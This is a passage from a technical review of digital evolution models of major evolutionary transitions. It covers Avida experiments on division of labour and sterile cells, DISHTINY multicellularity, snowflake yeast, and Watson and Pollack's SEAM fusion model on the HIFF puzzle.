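None of the protocell models starts with units that can reproduce alone. Genes need replicases, and in the models by Takeuchi and his colleagues a molecule needs another to catalyse its copying. As the units evolve, they become even less able to reproduce independently. A gene on a chromosome replicates only along with its neighbours, although in the simulations by Szilágyi and colleagues it can break free and replicate separately again. The catalysts in the 2019 model lose more, because they leave no descendants.

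Among the simulations of endosymbiosis, only Symbulation begins with two populations that can live apart, and many of its symbionts still live apart from hosts at the end. Von der Dunk and colleagues obtained stronger dependence between partners, but only after requiring them to live together. No simulation covered here begins with free-living partners and ends with partners that cannot separate.

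Groups reproduce in nearly all the simulations, always because the programmer made them do so. But the resemblance between parent and offspring is partly evolved. Chromosomes make a daughter protocell more likely to inherit a working set of genes, and the host that waits for enough symbionts makes its offspring more alike. Both traits arose by selection and improve how the larger unit reproduces.

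The protocell models come closest to adding a level. Szilágyi and colleagues find that once chromosomes have spread, the stochastic corrector goes on working with chromosomes in place of genes, so a new unit has formed between two existing levels, the gene and the protocell. Protocells cannot join each other, and no holobiont can enter another, so no higher level can evolve in these programs. Simulating more levels would also take a lot of computing time. Some of the 2024 runs, which had no level above the host and its symbionts, took more than six months.

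## Groups of digital organisms in Avida

Avida organisms copy themselves, as Tierra's did, whereas in the models of protocells and endosymbiosis the program copies a unit whenever its rules allow. Heather Goldsby, who began this work as a doctoral student at Michigan State University, has used Avida with several colleagues to study what happens to the members of a group once the group reproduces as a whole. Most of her groups consist of close kin, so the experiments are mainly relevant to fraternal transitions, such as the origins of multicellular bodies and insect colonies.

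### How an Avida organism lives

An Avida organism consists of a circular list of instructions, its genome, and a virtual processor that executes them. *Digital Sex* (Misevic, 2006) describes how organisms reproduce. A copy instruction duplicates the genome one instruction at a time and occasionally writes the wrong one. A divide instruction then splits the doubled genome in two. The offspring goes into a cell of a grid and overwrites any organism already there, so organisms that reproduce quickly tend to replace slower ones.

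An organism earns extra processor time, and so runs faster, by correctly performing rewarded logic tasks. In each task, it reads in binary numbers, combines them bit by bit according to a rule such as AND, and outputs the result. An organism's rate of reproduction is its processor speed divided by the number of processor cycles it needs to make one offspring, so it can reproduce faster by doing more rewarded tasks or by copying itself in fewer cycles. Researchers measure time in updates, during which each organism executes 30 instructions on average.

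Ray set no goals for his programs in Tierra. In Avida, the experimenter decides which tasks earn a reward and how much, so Avida is closer to a controlled experiment than Tierra is.

### Groups behind walls

Goldsby divides the world into 400 separate grids of five by five cells. An organism's offspring always stays in its parent's grid, so each grid holds one group of up to 25 members. In the experiments on switching costs and on sterile cells, rewards for tasks go to the group, not the individual. Each of nine tasks draws on its own resource, which gains one unit per update and loses 1 per cent of its stock. Each performance of a task yields 5 per cent of the remaining stock. With a stock of 100 units, the first performance yields 5 units and the next 4.75, so a group does better by varying its tasks. A group that performs only one task takes about 600 updates to reproduce.

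Once the group has collected enough, usually 500 units, the program picks another grid at random, clears it, and places a single founder there. The founder copies itself until it fills the grid. Because every group grows from one founder, its members are nearly identical genetically.

### The cost of switching tasks

Adam Smith argued that workers who keep to one job save the time that others lose in switching between jobs. Goldsby (2011), in *The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms*, tested whether this saving could cause specialists to evolve. Organisms lost 0, 25 or 50 processor cycles each time they changed tasks, depending on the treatment. She ran 50 trials of each treatment for 200,000 updates, followed by 1,000 updates without mutations to clear out recent defects. She measured division of labour by how much an organism's identity reveals about which task it performs.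 The score is zero if all members of a group do the same thing and rises as they specialise.

| Units a group needs to reproduce | No cost | 25 cycles | 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

At 500 units, the groups did five or six kinds of task whatever the cost, so they differed in how they divided the tasks among their members. The effect of the cost nearly disappeared at 1,000 units because groups specialised even without one. The nine resources start with a total of 900 units, too few for these groups to reproduce, so the groups had to keep collecting as new units flowed in. They could do this fastest when different members worked on different tasks at the same time.

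To see how the members coordinated, Goldsby replaced some of their instructions with ones that do nothing. In groups that did logic tasks, removing the instructions for sending and reading messages cut the median score from about 1.05 to zero, while removing the instructions that sense location made no real difference. The opposite happened in groups whose members earned resources by choosing one of 25 numbered roles. One such group filled 24 of the 25 roles because each organism set its role to its column number plus five times its row number.

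Goldsby's work with biologists on the same experiment bears more directly on major transitions. In a 2013 summary accompanying the data from their 2012 paper *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor and shifts in individuality*, Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues report that members of groups with high switching costs often could no longer perform tasks in isolation, which they describe as a loss of autonomy at the lower level. In an article for the BEACON Center, Goldsby gives the example of a colony that did seven kinds of task but whose members, placed alone, did only one. The members had evolved to send their results to neighbours, who used them in harder tasks, much as leaf-cutter ants pass work along a line.

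This dependence is real but easy to overstate. Like an isolated member of this colony, the ancestor could do only one task, NOT, so the isolated member was no worse off in that respect. Members did the other six tasks only in the group. The comparison also covers only tasks, not copying, and a founder still has to copy itself alone in every new grid.

*Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* describes a separate model of insect colonies, in which identical workers also became specialists when the colony lost time to task switching. In *Group size and labour demands determine division of labour*, workers instead specialised because they became better at whatever task they had first taken up. Evidence that real insects lose time when switching tasks has been limited, although *Task switching is associated with temporal delays in Temnothorax rugatulus ants*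 reports that ants do.

### Dirty work and sterile cells

In the experiments on switching costs, the program stored a copy of each group's genome and built the next founder from it. No member could become an ancestor of another group, so members had no reproduction to give up and sterility could not evolve.

Michod and Bendich had proposed a reason for some cells to give up passing on their DNA. Energy metabolism produces reactive forms of oxygen that damage DNA, so a body can protect its genes by keeping a few cells quiet and leaving the damaging work to cells whose DNA won't reach the next generation. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) built this trade-off into Avida in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*. Whenever a cell performed any task except NOT, each instruction in its genome had a fixed probability of mutating. The program chose the founder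 of each new group at random from the parent group's cells, and the founder kept any mutations it had. A new instruction let a cell exclude itself and all its descendants in the group from being chosen.

Goldsby and colleagues ran 30 trials at each level of damage. Barred cells stayed rare when tasks did no damage. They were most common when each mutagenic task had a 0.00075 probability of changing each instruction. At that level they made up 71.6 per cent of cells and did 99 per cent of the mutagenic work. The average barred cell performed 64 mutagenic tasks, compared with 0.6 for the average eligible cell. In a genome of 100 instructions, this would cause nearly five changes in a barred cell and 0.04 in an eligible one. At the highest level, 0.075, a single task would change seven or eight instructions out of 100. Groups at that level avoided mutagenic tasks, and few cells became sterile.

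In the lineages that Goldsby and colleagues traced, some cells began to do much more of the mutagenic work while all cells could still found new groups. The group reproduced faster, but it risked drawing a damaged founder. Later mutations removed this risk by making the hard-working cells bar themselves from founding groups. When the program instead spread the damage evenly over all eligible cells, so that hard-working cells were no longer worse founders than the others, only 6.4 per cent of cells became sterile.

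Sterile cells also let groups do work that had been too dangerous. In another experiment, tasks became progressively more mutagenic. Sterile cells evolved in 27 of 30 trials, and in 24 of those, groups went on to perform the most damaging task. When cells could not make themselves sterile, groups performed it in only three of 30 trials, and less often. Groups with sterile cells aged faster, however. Late in life, they collected resources at 18 per cent of their youthful rate, compared with 40 per cent for groups that could not evolve such cells.

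### Why the genes for sterility survive

A gene that made every cell carrying it sterile would vanish in one generation. In the evolved groups, every cell carries the instruction that causes sterility but executes it only under certain conditions, such as receiving a message from a neighbour or being at a particular position in the grid. The founder of a new group therefore passes on the instruction without having executed it. In 29 of the 30 trials at the most favourable level of damage, cells' behaviour depended on messages.

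Hamilton's rule, *rB* > *C*, explains why selection favours this. If all 25 cells in a group are eligible, each has a 1 in 25 chance of being the next founder. If one cell becomes sterile, the chance for each of the other 24 rises to 1 in 24. Together they gain 24 × (1/24 − 1/25) = 1/25, which is what the sterile cell lost. In a clone, relatedness *r* is 1, so sterility doesn't change the shared genes' chance of being passed on, and any benefit from the extra work or from a founder with fewer mutations is a net gain. Mutations in the cells lower *r* somewhat.

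An Avida cell gives up unusually little by becoming sterile, because its group always leaves one founder at a time, however many cells are eligible. An ant colony in which more females lay eggs might well raise more young, so a worker ant can give up more. She is also less closely related to the young she raises than an Avida cell is to its clone-mates. Avida cells are more like the cells of an animal's body than the members of an insect colony.

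A working cell can still cheat by losing the instruction that bars it from founding a group. At the most favourable level of damage, about seven cells in 25 remain eligible, so the cheat's chance of founding a group rises from zero to about one in eight. Goldsby and colleagues disabled the instruction in some cells of evolved populations. These cheats spread at first, then died out over the following 2,000 updates because the groups they founded were more likely to pass on damaged genomes.

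Goldsby and colleagues suggest that the same trade-off may operate in insect societies. Queens can live a hundred times as long as workers. Foraging flights raise a bee's metabolism and its production of reactive oxygen, so a queen that stays in the nest may be leaving mutagenic work to others. The Avida experiments cannot test this analogy. In many insect colonies, workers also take up different tasks as they age, and Pierce (2012), in *The Evolution of Temporal Polyethism*, studied how this pattern might evolve. Goldsby's dissertation includes a related experiment in which certain tasks could kill the organism performing them. The organisms evolved to do safe tasks when young and dangerous ones later. In one group, members did the safe task and reproduced, did both again, and then repeated the dangerous task until it killed them. With three tasks, the order was usually the same, but not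 all the differences were statistically significant.

### Individual gain against group gain

In the dirty-work experiment, cells gained no speed from tasks, so selection on individuals did little to favour one task over another. In *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) made selection within groups conflict with selection between them. Each organism could be rewarded for only one of five tasks. The two easiest doubled its speed, the next two tripled it, and the hardest quadrupled it, so selection within a group favoured the task with the largest reward. But every 100 updates the program held 400 tournaments, each among five randomly drawn groups, and copied the group that performed the most kinds of task. It copied all 25 members, with mutations, instead of a single founder.

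| Selection acting in the experiment | Average number of tasks per group (maximum 5) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.89 |
| Within groups only | 0.77 |
| Between groups only | 4.46 |
| Both | 4.51 |

These are averages over 30 trials. Unequal rewards did not stop groups from evolving a full range of tasks. The conflict was mild, though, because every task gave the individual some reward. Goldsby and colleagues then made every task slow the organism performing it by between a quarter and three-quarters. Groups still evolved to perform 3.66 tasks on average, so selection between groups could make members do work that harmed their own reproduction.

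Whether organisms stayed in their group mattered most. When 5 per cent of offspring went to a different group, the average fell from 4.51 tasks to 2.99, and at 20 per cent it fell to 2.05. Holding tournaments every 500 updates instead of every 50 lowered the average by less than one task.

Goldsby and colleagues also examined the makeup of the successful groups. In 18 of the 30 trials with both kinds of selection, the members were close relatives, whose genomes differed by about four instructions on average. In 11 trials they differed by about 33, and distinct lineages did different tasks. The last trial was an outlier with a difference of 400. The lineages in mixed groups coexisted, although the problem in an egalitarian transition is that the lineage with the most highly rewarded task should crowd out the others. Organisms with higher speeds spent more processor cycles on each offspring,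 which kept the lineages' rates of reproduction close together. After 10,000 updates without tournaments, more than 85 per cent of the organisms had shifted from this balance towards faster reproduction.

That restraint evolved, but the program supplied the conditions for it. Copying a whole group carries every lineage into the next generation in the same proportions, which doesn't happen automatically in any natural partnership. When the program founded groups from three members drawn at random, the members became practically identical. Drawing 25 members at random, with repeats, gave an average difference of 15.3 instructions, almost the same as the 15.2 for groups copied whole when the outlier is left out. Goldsby and colleagues also conclude that drawing 25 members reduces diversity, but they include the outlier, which raises the average for groups copied whole to 28.0.

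### Sex

Avida researchers have also studied sex, which was on the 1995 list of transitions. Misevic added an instruction that sends an offspring to a "birth chamber", where it waits for another, swaps a stretch of genome with it, and returns to the population. He let 960 populations, half of them initially asexual, mutate freely between this instruction and ordinary division while substances in their environment alternated between food and poison. Sex did best when the substances changed every ten updates and the benefit of food was much larger than the harm from poison. More than 65 per cent of populations in that setting were mostly sexual at the end, while asexual reproduction prevailed where change was slow. Misevic writes that sex evolved "de novo". Asexual populations did become sexual, but through a single mutation that gave them a complete mating system he had written. Sex in Avida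 also lacked the usual disadvantage of producing males, which can halve a sexual population's growth, because both recombined offspring entered the population. The experiments therefore address why sex spreads and persists, but not how it originated.

An earlier study, by Claus Wilke and Chris Adami in 2001, came closer to addressing the origin of sex. According to Caltech, they found that digital organisms under high mutation rates become robust to single mutations but, as a consequence, more vulnerable to several at once. Selection then removes heavily mutated offspring, which makes recombination more advantageous. They concluded that such stress could push asexual organisms towards sex, but they did not observe the change.

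### Imposed walls and what they allow

The main objection to Goldsby's experiments is that they begin after a major transition has already happened. On Earth, cells had to evolve ways to stay together and produce new groups. In these experiments, walls keep offspring in their parent's group. The program counts the group's resources, picks a founder and empties a space for it, and no organism needs any code for this. In Szathmáry's terms, the researchers built in the formation of the larger unit and studied its later transformation.

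One reply is that this control makes it possible to test causes. Goldsby and colleagues could change the cost of switching or the damage from a task while holding everything else constant. They could also move mutations from the cell that had caused them to another, which no biologist could do with living tissue, and so show that it matters which cell is damaged. If groups formed by themselves, their size, relatedness and timing would all vary at once, and it would be much harder to tell which had produced sterile cells.

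The reply is convincing about division of labour and sterility, but it does not apply to the origin of groups. In the migration experiment, letting one offspring in 20 cross the walls eliminated a third of the tasks, so the results depend heavily on the walls. A lineage that had to evolve its own walls might never reach the conditions in which Goldsby's results hold.

The ancestor could copy itself, and founders still do, but no lineage can last outside a group because the program provides nowhere else to live. The program's rules therefore partly impose the members' dependence on the group, as they did for the holobionts of von der Dunk and colleagues. In the dirty-work experiment, cells evolved so that most leave no descendants beyond their own group. The eligible cells rely on these cells for speed but perhaps not for survival, since a group that performs only the NOT function can still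 reproduce slowly.

The groups reproduce, and their offspring resemble them closely because a single founder carries all the instructions for the group's development. The programmer supplied the group's boundary and means of reproduction, the rewards for tasks, and the instruction that makes a cell sterile. The organisms evolved the allocation of tasks, the signals that coordinate it, and the conditions under which a cell becomes sterile.

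No further level can evolve, however long the experiment runs, because a group cannot hold more than 25 members, join another group or become a member of something larger. Avida has also been used with the MODES toolbox, which measures open-endedness more generally. The International Society for Artificial Life lists MODES among studies of complexity, not major transitions. A later system, DISHTINY, has no walls between groups and lets cells form groups within one shared space.

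## Digital multicellularity in DISHTINY

Matthew Moreno and Charles Ofria of Michigan State University built DISHTINY (Distributed Hierarchical Transitions in Individuality) to study how groups of cells become individuals without walls to hold them together. In Goldsby's Avida experiments, which Ofria co-authored, the software controls when a group reproduces and clears a space for its offspring. In DISHTINY, all cells share one grid and only cells reproduce. A new group forms when a daughter cell does not join its parent's group.

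### Cells, labels and waves

Each cell occupies one tile of a grid whose opposite edges are joined. It collects a resource and, once it has enough, can use it to place a daughter on any of the four adjoining tiles, replacing any cell already there. Every cell also carries a numerical label for its group. A daughter either inherits its parent's label or gets a new random one and founds its own group. Because labels pass only from parent to daughter, all the cells in a group descend from one founder, except in the rare case that two groups draw the same label. Cells can therefore recognise kin by their labels, and this recognition, together with shared descent, provides the conditions for a fraternal transition.

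In the first version, the resource arrives in waves. A wave starts at one tile and spreads outwards as a diamond for a fixed distance. The cell at the starting point becomes active and activates the neighbours in its own group, which activate theirs in the next step. A cell that is active when the wave reaches it gains one unit. A cell that is active where there is no wave loses five, and it dies if its debt reaches 11. Compact groups of medium size do best. If a wave covers 13 tiles, a group of 13 cells in the same diamond shape gains 13 units and a group of two gains only two. A group of 29 loses resource overall, because its outer cells become active after the wave has stopped.

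A second set of labels and waves works the same way on a larger scale. The small waves reach 3 tiles and the large ones reach 24, so every cell belongs to a small group inside a large one. A daughter cell can inherit both labels, only the large group's label, or neither.

### Small groups or large ones

In *Toward Open-Ended Fraternal Transitions in Individuality* (Moreno and Ofria, 2019), 15 numbers control each cell's behaviour. Some set how the cell divides its resources between its own store, a pool for its small group and a pool for its large group. Others set how likely it is to avoid replacing a member of its own group, how much it gives to a daughter that founds a new group, and how likely a daughter with a mutation is to kill itself. Evolution can adjust these numbers but cannot produce any behaviour the researchers have not programmed.

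Moreno and Ofria started 50 populations from random cells and ran each for 20 million time steps, or about 37,000 cell generations. To keep space available, the program regularly killed randomly chosen large groups until at least 5 per cent of the grid was empty. At the end, the most common genotype in 33 populations favoured the large group when dividing its pooled resources. In nine populations it gave the small group everything, in seven it gave the small group most of the resources, and in one it divided them equally.

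In all 50 populations, the most common genotype never replaced a member of its own large group. Cells surrounded by group members therefore stopped reproducing, while those at the edge continued. Moreno and Ofria count this as reproductive division of labour. It is weaker than the sterility that evolved in Avida, because an inner cell can reproduce again as soon as damage to the group exposes it.

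They then held contests between three genotypes: one that supported only its small group, one that divided its resources equally, and the one that gave the largest share to its large group. The large-group genotype won all 50 contests and made up about 90 per cent of the cells after 1.5 million steps. Because every contest used the same three genotypes, the results are strong evidence about those genotypes but weaker evidence about the strategies in general. The contests also ran without mutation, which probably helped the large groups. However, in the evolving populations, where mutation continued, cells that gave more to their large groups also reproduced faster.

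To separate the effect of the waves from that of the labels, Moreno and Ofria ran 50 more populations in which every cell received the same steady income and the labels only identified kin. Cells still pooled resources and almost never replaced members of their large group. But the probability that a mutated daughter would try to kill itself averaged 0.18, compared with 0.5 expected without selection and 0.68 in the 41 populations of the original experiment whose most common genotype gave something to its large group. Moreno and Ofria concluded that recognising kin produces some features of a higher individual but not a full transition.

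Moreno and Ofria consider it debatable whether the 33 populations that favoured large groups went through two transitions in a row, from cells to small groups and then to large ones. A cell could start contributing to its large group without ever having supported its small one, and support for the large group often seemed to replace support for the small one completely. In an insect colony, by contrast, each insect's cells still work together as a body. Moreno and Ofria attribute this difference to the behaviours they had written by hand, which treated both kinds of group in the same way.

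### Evolving programs

*Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System* (Moreno and Ofria, 2022) replaced those behaviours with a genetic program in each cell. The program is made of small modules, each of which runs when a matching signal arrives from the environment, a neighbour or the cell itself, somewhat as a gene becomes active. Each cell runs four copies of the program, one for each neighbour. The instructions let a cell reproduce, share resources, send messages, check whether a neighbour is kin, and kill itself. The first programs were random, so the conditions for using each instruction had to evolve.

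Moreno and Ofria compared four treatments, which combined one or two levels of group with two ways of distributing resources. Either every cell received resources at the same rate, or the waves rewarded medium-sized groups, on the order of 100 cells. Every treatment had 40 populations, each on a grid with room for 3,600 cells, and 156 of the 160 populations completed about a million time steps.

In all four treatments, cells reproduced less inside groups than at their edges. A birth in the middle of a group destroys another member, so this restraint benefits the group. Cells also gave more resources to members of their group than to unrelated neighbours, even when Moreno and Ofria left out gifts between parents and daughters.

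Both results held where resources were spread evenly, which partly answers a criticism of DISHTINY. *Emergent Collective Reproduction via Evolving Neuronal Flocks* (2024) contrasts DISHTINY, where coordination lets cells harvest more, with VitaNova, a simulation whose agents form reproducing groups without any direct reward for cooperating or gathering together. The resource waves in DISHTINY do reward coordination, but the even treatments had no such reward. They did have reliable labels and a crowded grid where daughters are born next to their parents, so a cell's neighbours are often its relatives.

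The programs also evolved different ways for groups to reproduce. In one strain, the parent group and its offspring had no special relationship after the founding cell's birth. In another, new groups budded off and went on cooperating with their parents. In other strains, new groups either arose at the parent's edge and quickly took over most or all of its space, or arose in its middle and replaced it from the inside.

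### What happens when a trait is switched off

To test whether a trait was useful, Moreno and Ofria replaced the instructions that produced it with ones that do nothing. They placed ten cells of the original strain and ten of the altered strain on an empty grid, and the strain with more cells at the end won. They ran each contest 20 times. A strain no fitter than its altered version would have about a one-in-a-million chance of winning all 20.

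| Trait switched off | Wins for the original strain, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Control of which program modules are active, in the strain whose offspring groups arise inside the parent | 20 |
| Founding of new groups, in the same strain | 20 |
| Messages between cells | 20 |
| Resource sharing, in the same strain as the messages | 20 |
| Messages between cells, in a second strain | 19 |
| Sensing whether a neighbour has more resources | 20 |
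| Messages within cells, which arrange small groups into thin strands | 6 |
| Cell suicide, where it causes 2 per cent of deaths | 18 |
| Cell suicide, where it causes 15 per cent of deaths | 20 |

In the first strain with messages, the messages made cells share less and made the flow of resources uneven. But 18 per cent of its cells had saved enough to reproduce, compared with 6 per cent in the version without messages, and Moreno and Ofria suggest that this explains the strain's advantage. A striking pattern may not be an adaptation, however. The strands were the most elaborate shape in the study, yet the strain that formed them did no better than one that did not. (Equally fit strains would produce a score of six or lower about 6 per cent of the time.) Moreno and Ofria suggest that the strands spread by chance or had once helped against a competitor that no longer existed.

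Cell suicide is the clearest case of a cell acting against its own reproduction. Both strains competed less well without it, which suggests it was not just a fault they tolerated. When Moreno and Ofria removed the suicide instructions and instead killed cells at random at the same rate, the original strains still won at least 18 of 20 contests, so the timing and place of suicides mattered too. Suicide probably evolved because it helped related cells, as with Avida's sterile cells. DISHTINY adds to this benefit. According to the study's preprint, *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System* (Moreno and Ofria, 2021), neighbours that a dying cell has named as heirs receive its stored resource and, in a suicide, half the resource needed to make a cell.

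The strain with the lower suicide rate evolved without any reward for group size. This goes beyond the 2019 result, in which selection acted against suicide when resources were even, although only a mutation could trigger suicide in that study.

Moreno and Ofria searched all their populations for signs of each trait and examined the most promising strains. They call the result an anecdotal sample, so it doesn't show how often such traits evolve. Only two strains had suicide rates several orders of magnitude above the rest.

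### Novelty, complexity and adaptation in one lineage

The York participants listed adaptive novelty and growing complexity as separate hallmarks of open-ended evolution. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria, 2024) follows one DISHTINY lineage to see whether novelty, complexity and adaptation rise together.

For this experiment, Moreno and colleagues changed the rules so that a cell's income rose with the size of its group up to 12 members. Above that size, its savings decayed faster as the group grew. The program also penalised any lineage that made up more than half of the population, which kept two unrelated lineages alive. They evolved 40 populations in 101 sessions of three hours each, then chose one population because its groups had an unusual, asymmetrical shape. They took the most common genome from one of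 its lineages at the end of every session.

Novelty meant a new body form, identified by watching videos of the cell groups. Ten forms appeared. Early cells lived alone or in small groups. Larger, symmetrical groups appeared in session 14, and groups shaped like a horizontal bar in session 15. From session 45, some bars also grew vertically in a second stage. The lineage later went back to plain bars, apparently three times.

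To measure adaptation, Moreno and colleagues had each session's genome compete 20 times against the population from the session before. Fitness rose significantly in 57 of 100 comparisons, did not change significantly in 23 and fell in 20. When they tested the whole population instead of one genome, fitness had still fallen in 16 cases. These tests left out the other lineage. When it was included, the population did better than its predecessor in four of the 16 cases, so it had adapted to its competitors.

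Their main measure of complexity was the number of essential instructions, meaning those whose removal lowered fitness. This number rose from 25 to 43 when the large symmetrical groups appeared. But it also rose from 27 to 46 between sessions 16 and 36 while the form stayed the same, and a later form gained fitness with fewer than ten essential instructions. A second measure counted the signals, sensor readings and outputs that cells used to their advantage. The first bars scored 17 on this measure and the symmetrical groups of the previous session scored 6, although the bars had fewer essential instructions (31 against 43).

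The researchers studied only one lineage, which they chose for its appearance, so their results show that novelty, complexity and fitness can diverge but not how often they do. A researcher who finds a new kind of group in a simulation therefore cannot assume that it is more complex or fitter than its predecessors.

The lineage also does not show whether DISHTINY is open-ended. The number of essential instructions peaked at 48 around session 39, then levelled off and fell. Part of the fall may come from the method, because later genomes ran more slowly and the timed contests covered fewer steps. Genomes kept growing, from 100 instructions at the start to about 1,500 near the end, but many of the added instructions had no effect on behaviour.

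### What the rules still supply

All three studies removed Avida's walls, but each added rules that favour groups and limit how long they last.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell behaviour | 15 evolving numbers | Evolving program | Evolving program |
| Advantage of groups | Waves (none in the control) | Waves or none, depending on the treatment | Income rises up to 12 members |
| Levels of group | Two | One or two | Two |
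| How the program ends groups | Kills random large groups | Ageing | Breaks groups into single cells after 8,192 steps |

DISHTINY's labels serve many of the functions that cell walls, sticky proteins and immune recognition serve in nature. Cells do not have to evolve ways to hold on to their daughters or tell them from strangers, and cheats cannot forge labels. In real organisms, recognition can fail, and parasites exploit the failures. DISHTINY cells still have to evolve a use for the labels, and they did so in every treatment.

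The ageing rule, which Moreno and Ofria describe in the preprint, bears on the claim that groups in the 2022 study evolved their own ways of reproducing. Every cell has a counter that starts at zero in the group's founder, is one higher in each daughter that stays in the group, and rises by one every 512 steps. With waves that reach six tiles, a cell whose counter reaches 9 can no longer add daughters to its group, and at 11 it can no longer collect resources from waves. So a group can grow for about 4,600 steps at most. If an old cell's program tries to add a daughter to the group, the system starts a new group with the daughter instead. A program that tried only to enlarge its group would therefore still produce offspring groups.

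Moreno and Ofria call the scheme heavy-handed, "enforcing rather than enabling a birth-death life cycle". They introduced it because mature groups have such an advantage over young ones that they would otherwise persist and slow evolution. The rule ensures that groups have offspring and that parents eventually give way. It leaves open where new groups arise, how much their parents invest in them, and whether parents and offspring then cooperate, all of which differed between strains.

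### DISHTINY and the four questions

Cells in DISHTINY can reproduce alone before groups evolve, which is an advance on most of the simulations in earlier sections. Early cells in the 2024 lineage often did so, but their descendants probably never lost the ability. In that study, the program broke up every group at the end of each session and started the next from a mixture of separate cells, so a strain that could not start again from single cells would have died out. The groups may be individuals by Rose and Hammerschmidt's definition, but there is no evidence of the mutual dependence that West and colleagues require. One could test directly for this dependence by forcing every daughter of an evolved cell to found a new group and checking whether the lineage survived.

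The groups reproduce, and their offspring resemble them because each new group grows from a single cell that carries the parent's program. Bars in one generation therefore produce bars in the next. Starting from a single cell also keeps conflict within a group low, though mutations still arise as the group grows.

Moreno and Ofria supplied the labels, the rewards, the ageing, and the instructions for sharing resources and committing suicide. Evolution determined which daughter cells stayed in the group, where cells reproduced, how large groups grew within limits set by the rewards, what shape they took, and when cells sent messages, shared or died. DISHTINY left more to evolution than Goldsby's experiments did.

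DISHTINY has two levels of group from the start, and the evolved cells do use the second. In the 2024 lineage, 58 per cent of births stayed in both groups, 35 per cent left only one, and 7 per cent left both. Moreno and Ofria say that the platform can handle any number of levels, and a programmer could certainly add a third label and a third kind of wave, but, as Turney has remarked, the system cannot add a level by itself. More computing power does not change this. Moreno and colleagues divide the grid between processors with Ackley's indefinite scalability in mind, and the system keeps 80 per cent of its efficiency on 64 linked machines. That makes room for more and larger groups, but not for new kinds of group. In 2019 Moreno and Ofria planned to let evolution work out the nesting and the groups themselves, but their later studies kept the labels.

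### Multicellular yeast

In the yeast that William Ratcliff and colleagues evolved at Georgia Tech, physics plays much of the role that labels and ageing play in DISHTINY. *Evolving Multicellularity* (Akst) describes the first experiment, in which single-celled yeast evolved into snowflake-shaped clusters in as little as 100 generations when the researchers selected for sinking quickly. A longer experiment skipped this step by starting with yeast that lacked the ACE2 gene, so that cells stayed attached after dividing. *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (Tong, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reports on its first 1,000 days, or about 5,000 generations. In all ten populations they studied, cells with a doubled genome became dominant within 50 days because they were larger and longer and so made larger clusters. Clusters that grew without oxygen became about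 20,000 times larger within 600 days. A cluster reproduces when crowding breaks off a branch, so nobody had to design its life cycle. Ratcliff sees this as a way round the problem that groups need a life cycle before they can evolve one. In *Evolutionary Transitions to Multicellularity* (2026), which summarises a new review in *Nature*, he writes that physics or the environment can provide the first one "for free". By this argument, imposing a life cycle in DISHTINY is less artificial than it seems, though a fixed timer is cruder than a breaking branch. DISHTINY's groups are more integrated in other respects. The yeast clusters are still undifferentiated, and *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* reports that a constant proportion of their cells keeps reproducing as they grow, whereas DISHTINY cells reproduce less inside groups and coordinate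 by messages. Ratcliff counts at least 45 origins of multicellularity among eukaryotes but only five lineages that became complex, and he regards the reason for this difference as the big open question.

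## Fusion as an evolutionary operator

In snowflake yeast and in DISHTINY, a group forms because daughters stay with their parents. Simulations of unions between unrelated organisms often treat joining as an operator, a step that the program applies to its population just as it applies mutation. The program merges two entities into one and from then on copies or tests the result as a single unit. Such a program can show how joining affects evolution and whether it leads to organisms that mutation alone would not reach, but it cannot explain why organisms join.

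### A puzzle with a trap at every level

Watson and Pollack (2003), in *A computational model of symbiotic composition in evolutionary transitions*, used a puzzle called hierarchical if-and-only-if, or HIFF, which gives a score to a string of bits. Each bit earns one point. Any pair of matching neighbours earns two more points, any block of four matching bits earns another four, and so on up to the whole string. For a block $B$ of length $|B|$ with left half $B_L$ and right half $B_R$, the score is

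$$F(B)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |B|=1\\ |B|+F(B_L)+F(B_R) & \text{if all bits of } B \text{ match}\\ F(B_L)+F(B_R) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

| String | Single bits | Matching pairs | All four match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 1100 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 1101 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Suppose a lineage has reached 1100. The best string, 1111, is two changes away. Changing any single bit, as in 1101, breaks up a matching pair and lowers the score from 8 to 6, so a lineage that changes one bit at a time and keeps only improvements is stuck. But if one entity has evolved 11 for the first two positions and another has evolved 11 for the last two, joining them gives 1111 in one step.

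The right two mutations at once would also work, so four bits are not much of an obstacle. The traps get wider as the string gets longer. With 128 bits, the length Watson and Pollack used, about 18 billion billion strings cannot be improved by any single change, and only two (all 0s and all 1s) have the top score of 1,024. Mutation would have to change 64 bits at once to escape the widest traps.

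### When a union lasts

Watson and Pollack's program, SEAM, starts with 256 entities, each of which specifies a 0 or a 1 at one of the 128 positions and leaves the rest open. It repeatedly picks two entities at random and combines their bits. Watson and Pollack assume that a union lasts only if neither partner loses by it, so SEAM tests each one. It fills the open positions with bits from other entities and checks whether either partner would score higher without the other. It repeats the test with up to 200 different sets of other entities and dissolves the union after a single failure.

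In the four-bit puzzle, a union of 11 in the first half and 00 in the second would not stay together. If other entities supplied 11 for the second half, the first partner alone would be part of 1111, which scores 12, while the union always scores 8. A union of 11 with 11 would stay together, since neither partner could score more than 12 in any combination.

SEAM found both of the best strings in all 30 runs. A program that used only mutation found neither in any of its 30 runs, nor did a genetic algorithm that recombined parents from a population of 2,000. Watson and Pollack had tuned the mutation rates of both of these programs. They had also shuffled the positions, so bits in the same block were usually apart and recombination was less likely to keep them together.

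SEAM needed the strict test to succeed. When Watson and Pollack instead dissolved a union only if a partner would do better on average, SEAM's entities filled up with badly matched bits, and it did about as well as mutation alone. The same happened when they filled the open positions with random bits instead of bits from other entities. In the successful runs, temporary groups assembled large correct blocks before any permanent entity did, and unions then made these good combinations permanent.

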